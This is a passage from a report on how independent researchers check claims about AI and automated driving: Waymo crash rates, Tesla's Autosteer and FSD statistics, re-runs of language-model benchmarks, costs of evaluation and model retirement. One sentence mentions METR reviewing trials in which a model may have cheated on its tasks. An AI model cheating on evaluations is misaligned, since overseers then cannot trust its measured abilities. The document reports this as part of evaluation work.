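In the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. This doesn't affect the 68% figure, which includes crashes without injuries, but it does affect the finding of 81% fewer injury crashes. Of the 33 crashes with occupied Waymos, 15 involved a known or possible injury to someone, compared with 6 of the 31 with empty ones. If crashes with empty Waymos had caused injuries at the same rate as those with occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. When possible injuries are also counted for human drivers, this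 would shrink Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 75% to 66%.

The group also said that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. IIHS instead found that front-to-rear crashes made up 30% of Waymo's 64 crashes and 31% of the human ones. Even among all 736 incidents from every company, the share was 36%, so the group probably used a different definition or period. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than people did. IIHS also estimated that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

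Shaun Kildare, the group's research director, called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year. This objection is weak for ordinary crashes, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo had, and the difference between 64 and the expected 192 is far too large to be chance. The objection is fair for deaths. The study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than them would have had none about a third of the time. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened on 19 January 2025, less than three weeks after the study period ended. Waymo does not publish a separate fatality comparison because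 it considers its mileage still too low.

### Easier roads and different benchmarks

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and IIHS excluded freeways from the figures for human drivers too. The mix of remaining roads still differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. IIHS could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

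The human figures also cover a much wider area than Waymo served. The San Francisco area in the study includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for location to correct for this. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes would account for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from the location adjustment, which compares Waymo with drivers on busier streets.

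If that adjustment is right, the IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, and if it is too generous, Waymo's own figures overstate it. The overall reductions in injury crashes are close, 81% from IIHS and 82% from Waymo, but they don't show whether the adjustment is right because they come from different underlying rates. IIHS divided 0.28 by 1.49, while Waymo divided 0.67 by 3.77, and both of the rates Waymo used are about two and a half times the IIHS ones. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's 0.67, which includes very minor injuries, with the unadjusted human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, though the years and cities don't quite match.

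IIHS therefore confirmed that Waymo's cars have a much lower crash rate than human drivers, both overall and for crashes with injuries. It did not test the claim of 95% fewer serious injuries. "We welcome this new research from IIHS, which confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses," Waymo said, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

Streetsblog, which campaigns for public transport, pointed out that crash rates leave out other dangers, such as Waymos that pass stopped school buses or block emergency vehicles. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues also make this point and say that a lower crash rate alone doesn't make a service "safe".

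### Why only Waymo could be studied

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The researchers identified 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, and 35% of all Cruise incidents met that threshold, compared with 18% for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not tell whether its cars crashed more often.

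The result for Waymo depends on a mileage figure that no outsider has audited. The conclusion would be reversed only if Waymo had driven about 17 million miles instead of 50 million, or had left out two-thirds of its reportable crashes. Concealment is conceivable, because NHTSA penalised Cruise for failing to report fully how one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in 2023. But hiding more than a hundred crashes, most of them involving other drivers, would be much harder than leaving details out of one report.

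IIHS also has some ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, and Waymo's data page quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness. IIHS paid for the study itself, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the institute as independent, but these ties are a reason to want a second outside analysis, which the public records allow.

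To reproduce the result, a second team would have to read a large number of incident narratives. Teoh and colleagues call their method "unsustainable" because that number grows with the fleets. Another analysis, whose data ran six months longer, to June 2025, had nearly 50% more incidents to sort. When IIHS published its results in July 2026, its data were 18 months old and covered less than a fifth of the driverless miles Waymo had accumulated by then.

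The higher damage threshold that NHTSA introduced in June 2025 should remove many trivial reports. Teoh and colleagues also want one record per crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and compulsory mileage figures, so that researchers can calculate a rate directly from the data. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

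## Tesla's Autosteer figure and the data released after a lawsuit

IIHS could recalculate Waymo's crash rate because Waymo publishes its mileage. When NHTSA announced in 2017 that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after a software update, it published neither the number of crashes nor the miles driven. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, sued for the data. After obtaining it, the firm found that NHTSA had left out many of the miles driven before the update, which inflated the earlier crash rate.

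### What NHTSA reported

Autosteer keeps a car in its lane. Together with a cruise control that adjusts to traffic, it makes up Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's full attention. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated, found no defect and closed the case on 19 January 2017.

In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) also compared how often airbags had deployed in 43,781 Teslas before and after Autosteer was available in them, using data from Tesla. The spreadsheet behind the comparison has 86 deployments over 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 over 235.9 million miles afterwards. Per million miles, that gives

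$$\frac{86}{64.8} = 1.33 \text{ before}, \qquad \frac{192}{235.9} = 0.81 \text{ after}, \qquad 1 - \frac{0.81}{1.33} = 0.39$$

The rate after installation covers all driving, including miles when the driver was steering. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless publicised the figure the same day, and Tesla cited it again in March 2018 after another fatal crash. In May 2018, NHTSA described its work as a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had only wanted to see whether the crash rate had risen, which would have been a reason to investigate further.

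Quality Control Systems Corp. requested the data on 24 February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the firm's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), NHTSA promised a reply by mid-April but sent none, so the firm sued in June. NHTSA then refused the request because it thought disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After the court issued an opinion against NHTSA's position, the government released the spreadsheet on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm had no outside funding for the lawsuit or the analysis.

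Salon (2019) counted 12 lawsuits since 2007 seeking NHTSA records. Nine had finished, and NHTSA had to hand over records in all nine.

### How missing miles create a false fall

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first after. For many cars, the two readings were far apart or at least one was missing. NHTSA left the unknown miles out of its totals but still counted the crashes.

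Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and 10,000 miles after it, with ten crashes in total in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles in both periods. If the earlier mileage is missing for 400 cars and the analyst enters it as zero, the rate before the update becomes 10 crashes over 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The rate afterwards is still 1, so the update appears to have cut the crash rate by 40% even though it had no effect.

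If $f$ is the share of the true mileage that the analyst counts in each period, the error follows a simple rule:

$$\frac{\text{measured rate after}}{\text{measured rate before}} = \frac{\text{true rate after}}{\text{true rate before}} \times \frac{f_{\text{before}}}{f_{\text{after}}}$$

In the example, $f_{\text{before}}$ is 0.6 and $f_{\text{after}}$ is 1. Missing miles do no harm to the comparison if the same share is missing from both periods. In NHTSA's data, the losses were much heavier in the earlier period:

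| Mileage records | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before (millions) | Deployments after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| No reading before or after installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
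| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The negative mileage comes from 11 cars with no final reading, for which NHTSA subtracted the installation reading from zero. That mistake hardly affects the result, but the second and fourth groups affect it a lot because they add 18 crashes and no miles to the "before" rate. Without those two groups and the 135 cars with other combinations of readings, the crash rate falls by 11% instead of 39%.

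The remaining 11% depends on the cars with a gap between readings. They drove about 59 million miles in those gaps, 2.6 times the mileage that NHTSA counted for them before installation. If all of those miles came before installation, the group's crash rate rose by about 60%, and if all came afterwards, it fell by about 77%. Splitting the miles evenly and adding the cars with exact readings gives 0.72 airbag deployments per million miles before Autosteer and 0.75 after. The even split is a guess, but the result fits the view of Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard, who wrote that Autosteer might make "little or no difference" (quoted in Morgan, 2019, *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*).

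NHTSA had stated that about a third of the cars had been driven before Autosteer was installed. Quality Control Systems counted 28,904 such cars, or two-thirds of the total. NHTSA had included the miles driven before installation for only about half of these 28,904 cars.

### Why the complete records don't prove a rise

For the 5,714 cars with exact readings, the deployment rate rose 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. There were only 32 deployments before installation and 64 after, so the 95% interval for the increase is wide, from about 4% to 143%. The firm also fitted a statistical model that accounted for mileage and found that the odds of a deployment were 2.4 times as high after installation.

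The firm did not conclude that Autosteer causes crashes. These cars are 13% of the total, and nobody knows why their records were complete when others weren't. The data also leave out any car that a crash destroyed before it could receive the software, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. Strangely, cars that drove further had lower odds of an airbag deployment in the model. The mileage may be unreliable, or cars may have driven less because they were being repaired after a crash.

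A better study would have compared these cars with Teslas of the same age that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA did not ask for data on them. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims, found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* printed the replies. Tesla objected that the firm had "dismissed the data from all but 5,714 vehicles" and pointed to newer figures from about two billion miles of driving. Randy Whitfield, the firm's statistician, answered, "We dismissed nothing." The report accounts for every car, and the firm had put the full dataset online. Tesla's objection is a fair warning about the 59% figure, but it doesn't make the 40% figure valid, because the problem with that figure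 lies in the other 38,000 cars. NHTSA said it was reviewing the report "with interest". The two officials responsible for its investigation had not answered the firm's invitations to discuss the data.

The re-analysis therefore left the 40% fall unsupported and the effect of Autosteer unknown. In a later investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA observed "a trend of avoidable crashes" involving visible hazards.

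### Goodall's adjustment for roads and drivers

In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot, but it did not give the number of crashes or the total mileage. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) examined eleven quarters of these figures, up to March 2021. On average, Teslas on Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

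Most of that difference could come from where people use Autopilot. A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. In a national study that recorded 3,500 drivers, people crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on non-freeway roads as on freeways.

Goodall calculated what each crash rate would be if 28% of the miles were on freeways, as in the national study. In early 2021, Tesla's figures implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. If $r$ is the freeway rate, then

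$$0.93r + 0.07(2.01r) = 23.9, \quad \text{so } r = 22.32$$

$$0.28(22.32) + 0.72(2.01 \times 22.32) = 38.6$$

The manual rate rose only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had a similar mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage that quarter fell from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, it fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted Autopilot rate was higher than the manual rate.

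Tesla owners are also older than the average driver. About three-quarters are between 40 and 74, and people of that age crash less often. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Goodall had no separate ages for Autopilot users, so the same adjustment applies to driving with and without Autopilot, and it affects only comparisons with the general public.

The 10% depends on the kind of crash Tesla counted. In the national study, crashes that set off an airbag were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere. If Goodall had used only those crashes, the adjustment would not have reduced Autopilot's advantage at all. But the study recorded only about nine of them, and Tesla said its own count included nearly any crash above about 12 mph, so Goodall used a broader category. The road data were also limited because they came mostly from the Boston area.

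Tesla continued to report far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it. For the third quarter of 2025, Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it. If the mix of roads were still the same, Goodall's correction would reduce the ratio between these figures from about 6.4 to 4. But Tesla changed its categories in 2021, so the old correction may no longer apply.

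### What Tesla publishes about supervised driving

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also drives on city streets but still needs an attentive driver. Tesla now publishes much more data on FSD than it did on Autopilot. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar device. According to All Global News' *Tesla Safety Report*, Tesla counts any crash within five seconds of FSD being active, which includes crashes where the driver took over at the last moment.

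Tesla's most quoted claim, that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, overstates the advantage. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had used unreliable comparisons in its case for approval in Europe. It had compared airbag crashes in Teslas with a national rate that included far milder crashes. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan compared only airbag crashes, the advantage fell to roughly three times, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). Even that comparison favors Tesla because its cars are newer, averaging 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for all American cars.

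Tesla's best evidence is a comparison within its own fleet. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, separates North American driving in 2025 by type of road. EVwire lists the reductions in major collisions, relative to manual driving in Teslas with active safety features:

| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions with FSD |
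|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 63% | 46% | 44.7% fewer |
| Arterial | 201 | 11% | 10% | 68.8% fewer |
| Urban collector | 423 | 22% | 33% | 49.6% fewer |
| Local access | 82 | 4% | 11% | 40.3% fewer |

These reductions mean that cars on FSD went 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions. Tesla argues on its safety page that this is the most valid comparison because all the cars report crashes through the same system. That is a good argument, and Tesla also deals with Goodall's main objection by separating the table's results by road type.

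The comparison cannot account for drivers choosing when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as construction zones. If people switch FSD off in heavy rain, those more dangerous miles count as manual driving. The results also describe a driver and the software working together, so they can't show how often the software would crash without a driver supervising it.

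Tesla's comparison with the "U.S. average" needs more assumptions. For major collisions, Tesla uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing. It has no national figure for minor collisions, so it estimates one from the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas driven manually. Tesla concedes that such assumptions could raise or lower the average, but considers the benefit "clear and undeniable".

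In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, safety researcher Philip Koopman called the November 2025 version of the report "marketing puffery". Goodall told The Verge that FSD seemed on the surface to perform fairly well, but expressed "very little faith in these numbers" because of Tesla's past conduct.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that RDW's own data experts re-ran Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW also compared test cars running FSD in Europe with recent Teslas without it. These checks make a calculation error less likely, but other researchers cannot repeat them from Tesla's published totals, because they would need records of individual crashes and trips, with the conditions and the software version. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council told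 Reuters that Tesla should "give the data to a university" for verification.

Tesla reports that its European test fleet had no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles. This adds little to the crash evidence. The wording leaves out crashes Tesla blames on something else, and the distance is too short to expect a major collision at Tesla's own North American rate of one per 5.3 million miles.

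### Robotaxis and outside estimates

Tesla also runs robotaxis with no safety monitor in the car, and has released much less about them. In July 2026 its AI chief told investors that these cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" is not a standard category of crash. The distance was also short. At the rate IIHS found for human drivers around Austin, a fleet would average about 1.3 police-reported crashes in 380,000 miles, and would have none about a quarter of the time. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the total had passed one million miles by 3 September.

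To calculate a crash rate, outsiders have to combine the crash reports Tesla files under NHTSA's Standing General Order with the mileage Tesla chooses to announce. Motorhead (2026), a critical commentator, did this in November in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and found that crashes had grown faster than mileage for both supervised FSD and the robotaxis. Between January and September, airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance rose by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% on other roads, to 414.

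City driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. Even if city miles are twice as dangerous, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 4%, too little to explain a large deterioration. But a worsening rate doesn't by itself support the headline that Teslas are now less safe than human drivers. The federal count includes crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was last on, while Tesla's count includes them only up to five seconds, so the two can't be combined without care.

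The Washington Post sued for Tesla safety records that NHTSA had withheld. In April, Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported that the judge let the crash narratives and the hardware and software versions in Tesla's federal reports stay secret, because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. The judge found that NHTSA had not shown such harm for data on the conditions in which the systems are designed to work. Without the narratives, researchers cannot separate Tesla's minor contacts from its police-reportable crashes, as IIHS did for Waymo, even if Tesla publishes complete mileage.

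## What the cases share, where they differ and why reproduction is rare

Outsiders who checked AI capability claims had different levels of access to data, from only a company's published averages to eleven weeks with its internal data. One organisation published its results on the day of the announcement, while others took two years.

| Case | Form | What outsiders had | What they lacked | Money or labour | Time lag | Outcome |
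|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: eight models on GPQA Diamond | Re-run | API access, public questions | Developers' exact settings | Usually 16 runs per model | Varied | Confirmed |
| Epoch AI: o3 on FrontierMath | Re-run | API access to the released model | The December model, OpenAI's harness and computing budget | Not published | 4 months | Narrowed |
| ARC Prize: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Re-run | Model access, secret games | The model's private reasoning | About $358,000 at list prices | None | Narrowed to one harness |
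| Kapoor and colleagues: nine models on nine agent tests | Re-run | API access, public tests | Companies' exact set-ups | About $40,000 | Varied | Scores depended on the harness |
| Epoch AI: Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Re-analysis | Published scores | The model, partners' records | Not published | 2 months | Half confirmed, half open |
| METR: Anthropic's research speed | Re-analysis | Internal data, interviews | For readers, most of the key evidence | About 2.5 people for 11 weeks | 3 months | Public wording understated the acceleration |
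| GRASP Lab: π0 | Re-test | Weights and code | The company's own robots | More than 300 trials | Under a year | Partly supported |
| Huang and colleagues: their robot test on a second rig | Re-run | Everything | An independent team | About $1,050 in parts, 360 trials | None | Averages agreed |
| IIHS: Waymo's crash rate | Re-analysis | Federal crash reports, Waymo's mileage | Redacted narratives, audited mileage | Three people sorting 977 incidents | 18 months after the last data | Confirmed |
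| Quality Control Systems: Tesla's Autosteer | Re-analysis | NHTSA's spreadsheet | Mileage at installation for most cars | A lawsuit | 2 years | Unsupported |
| Goodall: Tesla's Autopilot | Re-analysis | Quarterly averages | Crash counts, mileage by road type | One researcher | 2 years after the last data | Narrowed |

None of these checks reversed a claim, but most supported only part of one, either because the claim held only under certain conditions or because outsiders couldn't test the rest. The missing information was usually something the company had but did not release, such as OpenAI's settings for o3's higher score or Tesla's crash counts.

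More expensive checks were not always more conclusive. Liu found errors in the Princeton leaderboard just by re-grading its published logs, which the Princeton team had already paid to produce.

### Differences between the fields

Anyone with an account can query a language model, so one organisation could check eight developers' scores on the same test. Matching the developer's conditions is harder. Epoch AI says that evaluators of open models have to experiment with hosting companies until they can replicate known scores, and that this is one of the main reasons these evaluations take so long. Even then, the developer may update or withdraw the model.

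A robot policy with public weights stays the same, but outsiders have to supply the robot, the room and the objects. A camera 2 cm out of place can ruin a result. There is also no natural list of tasks for testing claims about general-purpose robots. In a poster on their π0 trials, *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, Wang, Leonard and colleagues say they found it hard to test every feasible task rigorously.

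Nobody outside the company can repeat the driving behind a crash rate. At the rate IIHS found, Waymo's cars have one police-reportable crash about every 780,000 miles, so a tester who rode 100 miles a day would wait roughly 21 years for one. Outsiders therefore need existing records of the fleet's crashes and miles driven. Unlike a robot trial, which a laboratory can repeat, a crash rate from 2015 can't be checked if nobody saved the odometer readings.

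According to IIHS, NHTSA set up the reporting system behind the public crash records mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. A regulator can look for a faulty part without knowing how far the whole fleet has driven.

### Longer tasks cost more to check

Tests made of short questions need much less computation than they used to. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. HELM, a large collection of language tests, gave nearly the same ranking of models with a hundredth of the computation.

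Agent tests can't be shortened nearly as effectively. Keeping just the tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each remaining task still needs a long series of model calls. The most expensive tests require the agent to do research. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Repeating tests to measure an agent's reliability adds to the cost. Running everything in the Princeton study eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for a single run.

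Some checks cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the median cost of running one agent on eight tests at about $800. Cost becomes a problem when an evaluator wants to use the strongest models, test several agents or repeat trials. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) limited its tests of commercial web-research agents to 200 questions because of the cost. With a sample of that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

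*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of running benchmarks was rising even though a given level of performance was getting cheaper to achieve. As universities struggle to pay for testing, private firms such as Artificial Analysis do more of it, but they publish only some of their data.

AISI found that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate what agents can do. An outsider with a small budget may therefore stop an agent early and get a low score even if the company's claim is accurate.

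Staff time also limits independent testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that each model has a 50% chance of completing. METR runs about 1,000 trials per model. This could in theory take a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because staff have to repair broken tasks and review trials in which the model may have cheated. In May 2026, METR had not measured several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because METR pays experts to complete most of its tasks and times them.

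### Models disappear before anyone can repeat the work

Companies retire old models because keeping them available costs money. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) measured the effect on language-processing research. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues used a language model to extract the names of the AI systems used in 74,029 papers from 2018 to 2026, and matched the names to the companies' model retirement dates.

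Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In that group, 71.6% used at least one model that its developer had marked for retirement or shut down by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that was no longer available by then. Many papers used several models, though, and only 1,348 (about 7%) used closed models that were all unavailable.

An outsider may not know which version of a model to ask for, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. For the rest, Dong and colleagues often had to use the retirement date of a whole model family, such as GPT-4, so their percentages are approximate.

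In medicine, a model can be withdrawn before a study that used it is published. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, put the median time from publication to retirement at 538 days. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that named it in their abstracts were published after that. Wolfrath and colleagues used a commercial model, GPT-4o, to read those abstracts, so their study could also become hard to repeat if that model is retired.

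Models can become unavailable much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it measured were unavailable on 17 August 2026, about two months after the measurements ended on 11 June.

Most of these papers don't check company claims, but re-running an old launch score requires access to the same models, and access alone isn't enough. Angermeir and colleagues reviewed software studies that used commercial models in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), and found only five fit for reproduction. They repeated those five up to 30 times each and could not fully reproduce any.

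### Terms of use and academic credit

Some checks don't happen because the two sides can't agree on who may keep or publish what. METR runs its private tasks only through hosts that retain no data, which rules out some ways of accessing open models. ARC Prize skipped Claude Fable 5 for a similar reason. Contracts can also limit what happens after a test, as with Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's control over who sees the FrontierMath problems.

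Evidence that scientists get too little credit for reproduction is thinner. Dong and colleagues argue that reviewers' expectations follow the newest models, which can count against otherwise sound work on older ones. That would discourage people from spending months reproducing last year's claim. The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers that share their code and data, but Angermeir and colleagues found that a badge did not indicate whether a study could be reproduced. With only five studies, they could not identify anything that helped.

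The Pennsylvania robot trials suggest that new methods earn more recognition than re-tests. The team published the trials on a website and a poster. According to Wang and colleagues, the extension of that work, RoboArena, earned a talk at a robotics conference. A new method for comparing robots may deserve more attention than one re-test, but the difference in recognition may still draw young researchers away from re-testing.

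### Developers choose their own tests

Companies choose which results to announce, and they often pick tests that their competitors don't use. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. The study, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases.

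Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. GPQA Diamond was the second most popular, so Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers used one of the few tests on which such a comparison was practical.

Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, which suggests the practice is growing, though one year of announcements can't establish a trend.

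Companies have good reasons to change tests, since old ones become too easy or leak into training data. But outsiders have to set up more software and find more hidden faults for every new test, and after they have done that work, companies may never use the test in an announcement again.

Baack and colleagues read press releases and blog posts but left out the longer technical documents, where companies often report more scores. Their figures therefore describe what companies advertise and probably understate how much the full sets of tests overlap.

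Companies may keep highlighting a test even after its faults are well known. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. Of the times developers highlighted the test in 2025, more than 60% came after that report. An exact re-run of the test would repeat the errors, as it would with the first version of FrontierMath.

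### A driving test that didn't need a camera

Self-driving car research has a clear example of a score that others could reproduce but that did not support the conclusion people drew from it. In 2023, researchers commonly tested driving software on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The software receives a moment from a recording and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A program then measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's, and whether the car would have hit anything.

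In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small neural network only 21 numbers as input, with no camera images or laser measurements. The numbers encoded the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras. Its collision rate was slightly higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three cases in 4,819.

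Following common practice, the researchers set the command to "left" or "right" if the car moved more than 2 metres to that side during the next three seconds, so the command contained a hint about the movement the software was supposed to predict. Zhai and colleagues called their own network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

Another possible objection was that the network knew the car's earlier positions, which a human driver had produced. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed those positions and scored several planners with the same code. They also added a new measure, the share of plans that crossed the edge of the road. For one row of the results, they modified the planner UniAD to make fuller use of the car's own motion.

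| Planner | Uses cameras | Average error (metres) | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, modified | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Small network without earlier positions | No | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | No | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On the two usual measures, the network without cameras still matched the leading planners, but on the new one it did worst of the three and UniAD did best. This difference didn't appear on the usual measures partly because 73.9% of the recordings show the car driving straight ahead, so its current motion is often enough to predict the next few seconds. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect its surroundings, but its planning scores hardly changed.

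A re-run would not have exposed any of this. The version of UniAD that its developers released scored better than their paper had reported. Researchers found the problem by testing something that should have failed but didn't.

Researchers now put more weight on closed-loop tests, in which the software's decisions affect what happens next. For example, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) used nuScenes recordings but also had its planner drive routes in the CARLA simulator. In the simulator, a small steering error can grow until the car leaves the road, whereas in a recording the car follows the human driver's path whatever the software plans.

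Recorded tests are still common because they are cheap and easy to repeat. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends treating their scores only as supporting evidence, because the tests can't measure how errors accumulate or whether a car can recover. Tests on a newer set of Waymo recordings also score plans by human preferences, so one driver's path isn't treated as the only good answer. Simulator tests are limited in another way, because simulated traffic and camera images still differ from real ones, as Li and colleagues note.

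### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

The number of narrowed and unsupported claims in the first table doesn't show that most AI capability claims fail, because people are more likely to check a claim that looks surprising or has already caused an argument. Quality Control Systems went to court over a 40% fall in crashes, and probably nobody would have sued over a 2% fall. A check that finds a problem also gets more attention than one that doesn't.

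Selection can also favor good results. Outsiders could check Waymo because it publishes its driverless mileage, and a company with a poor safety record has less reason to do the same. Waymo's result is therefore weak evidence about operators that keep their mileage private.

Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison comes closest to a fair sample, because Epoch AI chose the models regardless of whether anyone doubted their scores. But it covers only one simple test, and even if the eight confirmed scores had been a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate would extend up to about 32%.

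To estimate a real failure rate, evaluators would have to choose claims before knowing which were doubtful, for example by drawing at random from the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues listed. They would also have to report how many of the chosen claims they could not test at all.

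## Voluntary arrangements that make checking routine

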